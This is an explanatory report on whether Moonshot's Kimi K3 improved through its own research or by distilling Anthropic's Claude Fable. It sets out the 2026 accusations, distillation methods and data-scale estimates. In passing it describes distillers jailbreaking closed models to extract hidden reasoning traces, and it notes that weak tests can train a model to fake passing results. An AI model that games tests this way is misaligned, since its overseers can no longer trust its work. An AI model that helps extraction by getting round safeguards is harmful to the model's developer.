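# Telling independent research from systematic extraction when a rival's AI model suddenly improves

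## What outsiders know when a rival's model suddenly improves

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The technique is common and lawful. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls it legitimate and gives the example of laboratories that distill their own large models into cheaper ones for customers. Disputes begin when the teacher belongs to a competitor that has forbidden the practice. If a developer releases a model far better than its last, the gain may come from its own research, from training on a competitor's outputs, or from both, and it is hard to tell which from the finished model alone.

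If a rival's model improved because the rival has been extracting a company's outputs, the company can close accounts and change what its service reveals. Those measures gain it very little if the rival has done better research.

### Kimi K3, July to September 2026

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Its predecessor of a year earlier had 1 trillion, according to the technical report *Kimi K2* (2025). Moonshot acknowledged in its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that K3 still trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The gap was small. K3 came third on the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, with 57 points, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with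 frontier-level results* (2026) reports that developers preferred K3 to both American models for front-end coding in blind comparisons run by the evaluator Arena. Gordon (2026) wrote in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* that analysts had not expected a Chinese model of Fable's strength until early 2027. K3 is therefore a candidate for a capability leap, meaning a gain between releases that is clearly larger than the developer's earlier progress predicts.

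Suspicion followed almost at once. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reported that users were sharing a screenshot in which K3 introduced itself as Claude. On 21 July the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told Fox Business that the authorities were finding "watermarks" of American models on "many of the Chinese models". In the technical sense, a watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer places in a model's outputs to recognise them later, such as a slight preference for certain words that only the holder of a secret key can detect. Bessent may have meant this, or he may have meant telltale phrases like the one in the Claude screenshot. His remarks, as carried by The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*, did not name K3 and came a day before the formal accusation, so they are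 weak support for it.

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made that accusation on 22 July. He wrote on X that the United States had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3, using an internal platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection. He also said that Moonshot had obtained servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand. CyberScoop noted that he gave no details of how the government knew about the distillation. The same day, Bessent said he was considering sanctioning the company and adding it to a trade blacklist.

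Moonshot did not immediately answer reporters. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the charge "entirely unfounded", according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. The most widely shared reply came from a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, who joked on X that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quoted him alongside outside researchers who complained that the government had given no justification. Xian left out that Fable had been available earlier, until the US government forced its withdrawal about a month before K3's launch. A later section examines the argument from dates more carefully than either side did in July.

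On 27 July Moonshot published K3's weights, as promised, with a technical report. On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI added to the American case with a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They wrote that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3, and they listed eighteen American models that Moonshot had supposedly used and the skills it was after, including mathematics and software engineering. The passage on Moonshot does not quantify the Fable data or include account logs or samples of copied text. The embassy rejected the advisory too, and Moonshot again did not immediately respond, according to Shepard's *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (2026).

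The government has published increasingly detailed assertions, and Moonshot has published a model and an account of how it built it. Anthropic's comment on the day of the accusation, from its policy executive Sarah Heck, was about the national security risk of Chinese theft in general; the company's disclosures from its own account records are separate evidence. None of these parties is neutral. In July, Fable cost $50 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one) and K3 cost $15, and American frontier companies have pressed policymakers to make copying harder. Moonshot was reportedly preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong, where a model whose strength comes from in-house research is worth more than a copy.

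### The terms

The clearest example of teacher and student comes from the same week as K3. Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 (the teacher) to generate early training data for its own model Inkling (the student), which it released on 15 July. The student doesn't have to be smaller than the teacher, though news reports usually describe it that way, as Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) does.

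An API is the paid interface through which software sends requests to a model and receives answers. An insurer's program might send K3's API a claim letter and get back a two-line summary, and Moonshot would bill the insurer for the tokens. A competitor's program can use the same interface to submit a hundred thousand programming problems and store every solution. Doing this for training, in an organised way, on a large scale, and against the owner's terms or access limits is more accurately called systematic extraction than "distillation", which describes only the training.

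Some models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. In an example on Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card, on the repository Hugging Face, a user asks for three random numbers. The model lists five in its trace and decides to give the first three, which the user then receives. Most closed developers hide the trace. A developer who wants to train a model on a rival's outputs has good reason to want it, because it contains the steps that the answer leaves out.

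Open weights are trained parameters that the developer has published, so anyone with the hardware can run and inspect the model. K3's weights total 1.56 terabytes, as Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* on the day they appeared. Fable's weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls, and customers see only what the interface returns.

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of learning, in which a model learns to predict text. Kimi K2 learned from 15.5 trillion tokens at this stage. Post-training covers the later stages that shape skills and behaviour, and its effect is easiest to see when the model's size stays the same. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by further post-training K3, and the new model scored 3.5 points higher on a set of Japanese financial examinations with the same 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *JFinBench* (2026). One form of post-training is reinforcement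 learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. This can produce large gains without a teacher model, for example when a model tries to repair a broken program fifty times and the developer strengthens whatever led to repairs that pass the program's tests.

Contamination is accidental distillation. People post answers from Claude and ChatGPT on public web pages, and other developers collect those pages for pre-training. These developers end up training on a rival's output without querying its model.

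Because most of the evidence in these disputes fits more than one story, it helps to have a measure of how far a piece of it favours one over another. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under the other. Take the screenshot of K3 calling itself Claude, and suppose (the numbers are invented) that 60% of models trained on Claude's outputs would do this at some point and 20% of independently trained ones would as well, through contamination. The ratio is 60/20, or 3. To use it, multiply:

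odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Two people can read the same evidence correctly and still disagree about whether a rival used distillation, because they began with different odds. If the evidence is three times as likely with distillation as without it, someone who began at even odds moves to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. Someone who began at 1 to 9 moves to 3 to 9, or 25%.

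### What an outsider can inspect

| Material | Who can examine it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| K3's answers and weights | Anyone, the weights since 27 July 2026 | Which texts trained the model |
| Benchmark scores | Anyone | How the model acquired the skill |
| Technical report | Anyone | Whether the account is complete |
| Training data and logs of training runs | Moonshot | Little, if the records are whole |
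| Account records for Claude | Anthropic, and in part the cloud firms and resellers that pass requests on | Whether anyone trained on the answers |

Anthropic is an outsider too. It can see what each account asked its models, but not Moonshot's training runs. Moonshot can see those runs, but it has a stake in what people conclude. The government may have intelligence linking the account activity to the training runs, but if so, it has not made the evidence of that link public.

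The public evidence is less reliable than it looks. Moonshot compiled K3's benchmark table from its own runs and other firms' published figures, and the test conditions were not the same for every model. K3 scores 42 on the long programming test SWE-Marathon against Fable's 35, but Moonshot notes that Fable hit "fallbacks" on 35% of the tasks, which may have lowered its score. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, K3 without tools scores 43.5 against Fable's 53.3.

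This kind of unevenness may itself be evidence of distillation. On 23 July the British and American government testing institutes jointly reported that K3's cyber skills were significantly below those of other frontier models. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) added weak mathematics and suggested that both gaps could point to distillation. This is plausible, at least for cyber, because Anthropic put guardrails over Fable's cyber capabilities, so a model trained on Fable's answers would have had few about hacking to copy. But a company that did all its own research and little of it on hacking would show the same gap. Without knowing roughly how common the gap is among independent models, nobody can say that the likelihood ratio is far from 1.

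Moonshot's 47-page technical report fills in part of what the company withheld in mid-July, when it had disclosed neither training datasets nor methods. According to the study notes *Kimi K3*, by Diogenes / Oratis, Moonshot's post-training began with fine-tuning on worked examples. Moonshot then used reinforcement learning to produce nine specialist versions, and finally ran what it calls multi-teacher distillation. This most naturally means that its own specialists served as the teachers for one general model. That technique is lawful and ordinary, so the word "distillation" in the report is not evidence that Moonshot distilled Fable. The report's account of the training also depends on Moonshot's candour, since it would read the same if some of the worked examples had come from Claude.

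The Insider thought that the release of K3's weights might clarify the model's origin. The weights do allow tests that an API does not, since anyone can now run K3 without going through Moonshot's servers and measure the exact probability it assigns to any sentence. But they don't include a list of the texts used to train the model.

### Were outputs taken, did they cause the gain, and was it forbidden?

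People on both sides of the K3 dispute have tended to treat these as one question and to assume that answering the part they find easiest also answers the rest.

Even if Moonshot collected many of Fable's outputs, it could have used them to test K3 against a strong rival, or trained on them in a small part of post-training, while most of the gain came from elsewhere. K3 has almost three times as many parameters as K2, and Moonshot claims that its new architecture and training methods get about 2.5 times as much out of a given amount of computing. The extracted outputs contributed only the part of the gain that would be missing had Moonshot not used them. Only Moonshot could measure that part directly, by training K3 again without the outputs, and it has no reason to pay for this.

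In the September advisory, the agencies wrote that the scale and sophistication of the campaigns "indicate" that distillation is the critical core of these companies' development. Scale shows how much someone took, and perhaps how much they valued it, but not what a 2.8-trillion-parameter model would have scored without distillation. Sceptics tend to understate what distillation could have contributed. Braden Hancock, a co-founder of the company Snorkel AI, argued that nobody could have trained a model as strong as K3 on Fable so quickly, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. If he is right, Fable cannot account for most of K3, but Moonshot could still have used Fable's outputs near the end of training, or taken outputs from older Claude models for years.

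Whether the use of a teacher model was forbidden depends on contracts and law, and the answer can differ between teachers of the same model. Thinking Machines used K2.5 to help train Inkling, and nobody accused it of theft. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes both GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for others to use, and Claude models, which Anthropic does not offer in China. Several of the researchers Shen quoted objected that model outputs carry no copyright, so it is wrong to call them stolen intellectual property. They may well be right about the law, but there could still have been a breach of contract, and the copyright question has no bearing on whether Moonshot took anything.

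### The DeepSeek R1 dispute

Much of this had happened before, in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model close to the best American ones on popular benchmarks and far cheaper. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that K3 also came close to the best American models but was not far cheaper. Technical commentators credited R1's architecture, its heavy use of reinforcement learning, and engineering under American chip controls. OpenAI then told several news outlets that it was reviewing indications that DeepSeek had trained on the responses of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms of service forbid using to train competing systems. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" of this, but the investment specialist Johnny Zou told the American broadcaster VOA that OpenAI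 had not yet presented any. OpenAI did say that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation and that DeepSeek was among those investigated, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

The law was also unclear. Mark Lemley of Stanford Law School doubted that OpenAI had much of a case even if DeepSeek had trained on its data. He and Peter Henderson had argued that terms restricting the use of model outputs may be unenforceable because the outputs are largely not copyrightable. They also said that no model developer had yet tried to enforce such terms through damages or an injunction.

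DeepSeek said nothing at the time. It responded in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. In the exchange with the referees, DeepSeek said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model, trained on the web, would have absorbed AI-generated text already posted there. Referees do not audit servers, so the denial of extraction rests on DeepSeek's word, much as the accusation had rested on OpenAI's. The banned accounts bear on whether someone took outputs, but nobody outside DeepSeek has been able to say how much of R1's performance depended on any such outputs.

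The September 2026 advisory renewed the charge with a list of American models, including GPT-5, that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1, so DeepSeek cannot have used it to train the R1 that started the dispute. DeepSeek could have used it for later versions of V3, and the agencies may have grouped several models under the two names.

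## How training on another company's model produces gains

A company with access to a rival's model can train its own model on the rival's answers, or on the reasoning that led to them. It can also have the rival's model grade its own model's work, or write problems for it to practise on. Anthropic described all four methods in February 2026, when it accused three Chinese companies, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax, of extracting Claude's outputs. The four methods need very different amounts of text and teach different things, so "Moonshot distilled Fable" could mean a small adjustment to K3 or a large part of its post-training.

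### Imitating answers

The simplest method is to send the teacher a large number of prompts, store what it writes, and train the student to predict that text one token at a time. If x is a prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the teacher's answer, training tries to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's next token, based on the prompt and the teacher's earlier tokens. A token to which the student assigns a 50% probability adds 0.69 to the loss, and one at 90% adds 0.11. Pre-training uses the same calculation on web pages and books. When developers train this way on worked examples, they call it supervised fine-tuning, whether people or models wrote the examples.

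Knowledge distillation in the original technical sense, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced in 2015, uses more information. Suppose that at some point in a program the teacher would write "for" with probability 60%, "while" with 30% and "if" with 10%. The stored answer contains only the word that came out, say "for". A student that can see all three probabilities also learns that "while" would have been reasonable. Its loss adds up over every token k in the vocabulary, weighted by the teacher's probability q:

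L = −Σₜ Σₖ q(k | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) log p(k | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Training a model to match another's token probabilities requires access to those probabilities. Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training, adds that the two models must share a tokenizer, the scheme that cuts text into tokens. A competitor seldom has either the probabilities or a shared tokenizer. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) found that OpenAI was the only laboratory still returning token probabilities for its newest models, and only with reasoning turned off. Google's interface rejects such requests for every Gemini generation after 2.5. A competitor could estimate the probabilities by asking the same question hundreds of times, but it would have to pay for every answer. Extraction from a closed model therefore normally means learning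 from text alone. The teachers in the multi-teacher distillation described in K3's technical report were probably Moonshot's own specialist models, in which case Moonshot did not have this problem.

Imitation works well for a narrow skill. Together AI's *Distilling Kimi-K3.1-Pro into Qwen3.8-27B* describes training a student model with about 1% of its teacher's parameters on the teacher's Lao translations. The student had been answering in Thai when asked for Lao. After training, it reached 93% of the teacher's score and could still write Thai. Together AI sells post-training and ran the test itself. Translation into one language is also much easier to cover with examples than software engineering.

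Training on new text can also damage unrelated skills. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) compared several ways of teaching small models the contents of documents, and every method lowered the models' average score on six general benchmarks. Llama 3.1 fell from 51.7% to between 38.1% and 44.4%, while Qwen3 fell only from 69.1% to between 65.8% and 67.9%. Moonshot would have wanted something very different from Claude than the contents of documents. Still, much the same training did far more harm to one student than to the other, which suggests that a company can't know what a batch of teacher data will do to its model until it tries it. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, makes the same point about fine-tuning in general, where researchers have often found that a particular teacher's outputs made the student worse.

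Long tasks cause a further difficulty because the student learns by continuing text that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own. After one slip, it may be in a position that none of the teacher's examples covered, where a second slip is more likely. A standard result in imitation learning theory is that if the student goes wrong with probability ε at each step on the teacher's examples, its total error over a task of L steps can grow in proportion to εL², so doubling the task's length can quadruple the error. If the teacher corrects the student's own attempts as it makes them, the error grows only in proportion to εL. Lambert warns that this is more of an analogy for language models, but it helps explain why developers like to have a teacher score every token that the student writes. This scoring also requires the teacher's probabilities, so Moonshot could do it with its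 own models but not with Claude.

### Learning from reasoning traces

Early results from imitation were disappointing. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged the models' answers to be close to ChatGPT's, but the models had hardly improved on tasks that the training answers did not cover. They had picked up ChatGPT's style but little of its ability. The finding concerns ordinary chat answers, which rarely show how to solve anything difficult, so it doesn't show that distillation can't do much, although people still cite it as a reason to think so.

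Reasoning traces show the steps that lead to an answer. For example, 467 whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 3 or 5, but a student model that trains only on "467" learns almost nothing it can use elsewhere. A trace would count the multiples of 3 (333), add the multiples of 5 (200), and subtract the multiples of 15 (66), which were counted twice. The student then trains to predict each of these steps, which also come up in thousands of other problems. Traces also contain habits such as checking a result or abandoning an approach that isn't working.

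DeepSeek's paper on R1 has the clearest measurement of the gain from distillation. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, and the model solved 72.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. A Qwen base model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with extensive reinforcement learning and no teacher solved 47.0%. A difference this large is hard to square with the view that distillation only copies style. But DeepSeek was teaching a small model with a much larger one of its own, and it had the complete reasoning traces. DeepSeek also concluded that going beyond the existing frontier might still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

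According to Lambert's lecture, distillers have responded to closed models hiding their traces by jailbreaking more aggressively (using prompts that get round a model's restrictions) and by turning to open models, which show their traces in full. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had Claude look at a finished response and write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have produced it. In a later phase of its own campaign, Moonshot tried to "extract and reconstruct" Claude's traces. A reconstruction may leave out the false starts in the real trace, so it could be less useful for training.

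In Shao's *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs*, Lambert said he did not know how much of the Chinese companies' activity was of this kind and how much was ordinary paid use. The proportion affects the size of the gain, because ordinary API answers are a less direct source to learn from. Chinese researchers seem to value the reasoning most. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, read Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 and concluded that step-by-step reasoning was "the prize".

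Even with full traces, the strongest model is often not the best teacher. The open dataset OpenThoughts3 contains 1.2 million examples of reasoning, which its makers generated with QwQ-32B, an older and fairly small model. In *Open models recap*, Lambert and Brand discussed why nobody had improved on the dataset by simply switching to a newer teacher. Lambert said that he and many others had tried this without success. He suspected that the student's earlier training was too closely matched to the old teacher. He was also unsure whether genuine Claude traces would make his institute's Olmo model smarter. Olmo is a fairly small research model, though, and Moonshot may have solved the problem without publishing how. Still, the quality of the teacher alone is not enough to predict how much a student will improve.

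### Using the teacher as a grader

In reinforcement learning, the student makes its own attempts and the developer needs a score for each one. Developers can score a program by running tests on it. Research reports and advice have no such tests, so developers write a rubric, a list of things a good answer should do, and have a strong model act as the teacher and grade each attempt against it. The student receives only the teacher's scores, not its text, and learns to produce work the teacher rates highly. Anthropic said DeepSeek had used Claude this way.

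According to Lambert's lecture, a human comparison of two answers costs roughly $1 to $10 or more, while a model's costs less than a cent. A model's judgements are also less noisy, but its mistakes tend to run in the same direction, whereas the noise in human judgements tends to average out. For example, models used as judges favour their own writing, so a student model trained against Claude's scores may learn to write like Claude even where that doesn't improve the work.

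Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued in July that grading had made distillation more important as reinforcement learning grew. Lambert replied in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the Chinese companies were not using the strongest models as teachers during reinforcement learning, because it would cost too much and help too little. He had said on the podcast with Brand that a large run involves tens of millions of attempts, and recalled that Thinking Machines' final run involved 20 to 40 million.

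If Fable graded 30 million attempts and each grade were 1,000 tokens long, the grades would cost $1.5 million at Fable's price of $50 per million output tokens. Having Fable read the attempts would cost extra, and for long programming tasks that could be many times more than the cost of the grades. This is a lot of money, but a company that trains frontier models could perhaps afford it. The number of requests looks like a bigger obstacle. Thirty million is almost nine times the number of exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot in February, and the student's training would have to wait for a slow outside service to return each batch of scores.

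A company can get around this by collecting a modest number of Claude's grades, training its own small grader on them, and running that grader on its own chips. Lambert himself thinks that the sample Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek may have gone into starting an internal model or a small experiment. His objection is strong against the claim that Fable marked every attempt in a large run, but much weaker against the claim that the student was trained with a cheaper grader that had learned from Claude's grades.

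### Using the teacher to write problems

Reinforcement learning also needs a supply of problems at the right level. In a common version of the method, the student attempts each problem several times and the developer strengthens whatever the better attempts had in common. If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, there is nothing to compare and the student learns nothing. Suppose it makes 16 attempts. On a problem that it solves one time in a thousand, the chance of at least one success is

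1 − 0.999¹⁶ ≈ 1.6%

On a problem that it solves one time in ten, the chance is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%.

Good problems are therefore hard but within the student's reach, and they come with a check that the student can't cheat. Lambert says that getting the prompts is now often the hardest part of building a training set. A strong model can write the problem, set up the software it runs in, and draft the tests. Anthropic said that one aim of the prompts it detected was to generate the "tens of thousands" of tasks that reinforcement learning requires. The tasks contain very little text compared with the attempts they produce. If 50,000 tasks each get 16 attempts, one pass gives the student 800,000 attempts to learn from, all written by the student itself.

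The method fails when the teacher writes bad tests. If a test accepts a program that prints the expected number without computing it, reinforcement learning will train the model to write such programs. A company can also buy problems. Shao heard from a researcher in Beijing that Chinese laboratories wait for an American customer's exclusive contract to run out and then buy the same dataset for a tenth or a twentieth of the price. This is one person's account, but if the practice is common, a company could get tasks of similar quality without querying Claude.

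The arithmetic above is also why developers put imitation before reinforcement learning. A student model that almost never solves a kind of problem can't teach itself to solve it. A few thousand worked examples from a teacher may raise its success rate from one in a thousand to one in ten, and then it can learn from its own attempts. Lambert calls this seeding, and according to Sequoia Capital, Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 this way for Inkling.

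### How much text 3.4 million exchanges is

Anthropic attributed 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot. It did not publish their length. At an assumed 5,000 tokens each, they would contain

3.4 million × 5,000 = 17 billion tokens

The table compares this with some training sets of known size. The open datasets and their approximate token counts come mostly from Lambert's lecture.

| Text | Examples | Tokens |
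|---|---|---|
| Stanford Alpaca, a fine-tuning set from 2023 | 52,000 | 10 million |
| Tülu 3, a fine-tuning set from 2024 | about 1 million | 500 million |
| OpenThoughts3, a reasoning set from 2025 | 1.2 million | 10 billion |
| Moonshot's exchanges at 5,000 tokens each | 3.4 million | 17 billion |
| Olmo 3's fine-tuning set | not given | 20 billion |
| Moonshot's exchanges at 25,000 tokens each | 3.4 million | 85 billion |
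| Kimi K2's pre-training | not applicable | 15.5 trillion |

Seventeen billion tokens is a lot of data for post-training, though too little to give a large model its general knowledge. The exchanges contain almost three times as many examples as OpenThoughts3 but only 1.7 times as many tokens, because the examples in OpenThoughts3 average more than 8,000 tokens each. People who dismiss the exchanges as trivial tend to be thinking of pre-training, since 17 billion tokens is only about 0.1% of Kimi K2's pre-training data.

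The result depends heavily on the assumed length of each exchange. Interconnects assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which is plausible for programming sessions in which the model uses tools, and would give Moonshot 34 to 85 billion tokens. But a company would throw away many of the answers as wrong or repetitive, and some of the exchanges may have been grading or task-writing, where the number of tokens is a poor guide to their value. Anthropic could also count only the exchanges it detected. It published its count in February, before Fable's release, so the count covers extraction from older Claude models, not Fable.

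The price is easier to bound, since 17 billion tokens of output would cost $850,000 even at Fable's $50 per million. Interconnects describes this kind of use as a shortcut to more computing power, because the teacher's owner runs the chips and the distiller pays only for what it uses. For a company that has money but can't buy enough chips, that computing power may be worth as much as the teacher's skill.

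### When a student can pass its teacher

A student that only imitates has a ceiling, which follows from the loss. If q is the teacher's distribution over answers and p is the student's, the average loss splits into two parts:

average loss = H(q) + D(q‖p)

H(q) measures how unpredictable the teacher is, and training the student can't change it. D(q‖p) measures how far the student is from the teacher, and it reaches zero only when the two are identical. Perfect training would therefore produce a copy of the teacher, including its mistakes. Actual training falls short because the student is trained on a limited number of answers and may be too small to reproduce them.

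The student model also can't imitate what the teacher model refuses to write, which may be one reason K3 is weak at hacking. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, K3 scored 32.2%. The leading American models, with their safeguards switched off for the test, averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

In April 2026, a White House memorandum treated the ceiling as a general rule, stating that models built by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer reliably true, citing the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1. That example now looks weak, at least for writing exploits, since GLM 5.2 scored 24.4% on the same ExploitBench test. But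 his general point is right, because developers rarely rely on imitation alone.

The easiest way to make a student better than its teacher is to discard the teacher's mistakes. If a teacher solves a type of problem 60% of the time and the distiller asks four times, at least one answer will be correct about 97% of the time (1 − 0.4⁴). With a reliable way to check answers, the distiller can keep only the correct ones, and a student trained on them may become more dependable than the teacher was on its first try. The distiller can also combine teachers with different strengths. Interconnects reports that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet once outperformed the larger Opus, and attributes much of that lead to internal distillation from Opus. Anthropic would have had full access to its own models, so the case shows that a student can surpass its teacher but is weaker evidence of how easily an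 outsider could achieve this.

Reinforcement learning removes the ceiling more completely, provided that the score comes from somewhere other than the teacher. If tests score the student's programs, the developer can reinforce any solution that passes, even one that Claude would never have written. If the teacher does the grading, the student is limited by the teacher's ability to recognise good work, which is often better than its ability to produce it, just as most people can follow a proof they could not have found. The student still has to succeed occasionally, so the developer's starting model still matters. Applied Compute's *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* reports that, on a difficult programming task, K3 took less than a day of reinforcement learning to match what a model about a tenth of its size had reached in several days. Applied Compute sells this kind of training and tested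 only one task, but most researchers would expect the larger model to learn faster.

A developer without a stronger teacher can even use the student model as its own teacher. Lambert's lecture describes how Cursor, a maker of programming tools, trained its Composer 2.5 model from Kimi K2.5. A judge checked the model's attempts for common bugs and inserted a hint where it found one. Cursor then trained the model to respond the same way without the hint.

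### The dispute over how much extraction can supply

Anthropic wrote in February that the Chinese companies' advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". It made the claim while defending export controls on chips, a policy that would look less effective if those companies had caught up through their own research. To support the claim, Anthropic reported how many exchanges took place and described what the accounts had asked for, but it did not publish a measurement of how much any model improved as a result.

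The Economist argued, in an article that Mint carried the same month, that distillation has become more powerful as frontier AI development has moved towards reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error. Reinforcement learning uses up computing power, which Chinese companies are short of. American companies also pay experts, such as mathematicians, to write step-by-step solutions to hard problems. A rival that collects the finished solutions from a chatbot avoids both the computation and the experts' fees.

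Lambert draws the opposite conclusion from the same change. In reinforcement learning, the student has to generate its own attempts, which takes most of the computing in that stage, and Claude's answers can't replace them. A few years ago, he says, a company could get close to the frontier by fine-tuning on a million good examples. Now that fine-tuning comes near the start of a long process, and reinforcement learning accounts for more of the final result. He expects the share due to distillation to keep falling. This is his judgement as someone who trains such models, and he offers no experiment that measures the share. He also has a stake in the question, because he has led post-training at the Allen Institute for AI, which builds open models with the help of synthetic data, and he worries that a crackdown on distillation would hurt academics and small companies. Braden Hancock, who doubted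 that anybody could have trained K3 on Fable in the time available, agrees with him.

The Economist is right that a teacher model can save a company much of the work of getting started on a new skill, and Lambert agrees. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which the American companies are far ahead. A rival could collect answers to that kind of problem from a frontier model, fine-tune on them, and continue with its own reinforcement learning. He told Brand that this could gain a company a few months in one field. Neither The Economist's article nor anything else published so far shows that a teacher model can also save a company the later work.

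Lambert also argued on the podcast with Brand that if distillation were enough, anybody could catch up with K3 or GLM 5.2 by training on their outputs, and nobody has. He said this within days of K3's release, so for K3 it was too early to tell. Inkling is a slightly better test, because Thinking Machines did use an earlier Kimi model, K2.5, as a teacher, and Lambert considered Inkling's scores decent but below the frontier. But Thinking Machines used K2.5 only to start Inkling's fine-tuning, which is far from trying to copy it. Microsoft AI (2026), meanwhile, reports that it kept model-written text out of the pre-training of MAI-Thinking-1 and taught the model to reason during reinforcement learning. If so, a company with enough resources can teach a model to reason without a rival's traces, though Microsoft might have got there sooner with them.

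Zvi wrote in *On Kimi K3* that distillation from Claude clearly contributed to K3 but was "nothing close to the whole story". He thought much of the distillation probably came from Fable, whereas Lambert thought the dates made any effect from Fable unlikely. Neither had access to Moonshot's records.

Nobody has published the experiment that would settle the size of the effect. It would seed two copies of the same base model, one with Claude's traces and the other with those of an open model a generation or two older, and put both through the same reinforcement learning. The older open model is the right comparison because a company that lost access to Claude would use the next best teacher. Brand, who works at the AI company Prime Intellect, doubts that such a paper will appear, because a company that wrote it would have to reveal how it had obtained the traces. Interconnected's *Why Do Some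 Chinese AI Labs Distill* predicts that cutting off the shortcut would be a temporary setback, and worst for independent companies such as Moonshot. According to Interconnects in early 2026, no other model quite matched Claude at carrying out long tasks with tools, though its lead would probably shrink within months. While that lead lasted, Claude's outputs could have made a real difference to a competitor working on such tasks. The same number of exchanges would have contributed much less in mathematics, which already had plenty of good teachers.

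## Gains from a lab's own work, and what timing and trend reveal

A developer can improve its model sharply without using a rival's outputs. It can make the model larger, get more from each unit of computing, train it on more reinforcement-learning tasks, obtain more chips, or build on ideas that other companies have published. Moonshot's account of K3 covers all of these except obtaining more chips, which the White House alleges Moonshot did. If these sources explain a gain as large as K3's, the gain itself is not evidence of extraction, although Moonshot could still have extracted outputs.

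### What changed between K2 and K3

K2 and K3 are mixture-of-experts models. Almost every layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. K2 has 384 experts in each of these layers and uses 8 per token, while K3 has 896 and uses 16. According to Moonshot AI, the active parameters, those used for any one token, rose from 32.6 billion to 104.2 billion.

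The active parameters largely determine the cost of training. A common rule of thumb is

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For K2's 15.5 trillion tokens, this gives about 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations. K3 would need about 9.7 × 10²⁴ for the same number of tokens, or 3.2 times as many. The real ratio could be higher or lower, because Moonshot has not said how many tokens it used for K3. NVIDIA, which hosts K3 for its customers, lists the training data's size, collection method and labelling method as undisclosed.

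If the 2.5-fold efficiency gain that Moonshot claims is also real, K3's pre-training may have been equivalent to about eight times K2's (3.2 × 2.5 = 8). Most researchers would expect a difference that large to produce a much better model even if nobody at Moonshot had ever queried Claude. Zvi doubted that K3 differed much from what one would have expected of a Kimi model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

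Moonshot measured the 2.5 figure itself. Beijing Fabu, the city government's news service, repeated it in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*, but that isn't an independent check. The figure also combines the effects of the new architecture with those of what Moonshot AI calls "refined training and data recipes". Text written by a rival's model could have helped improve the data, so the figure doesn't entirely separate gains from Moonshot's own work from gains that came from a rival's model.

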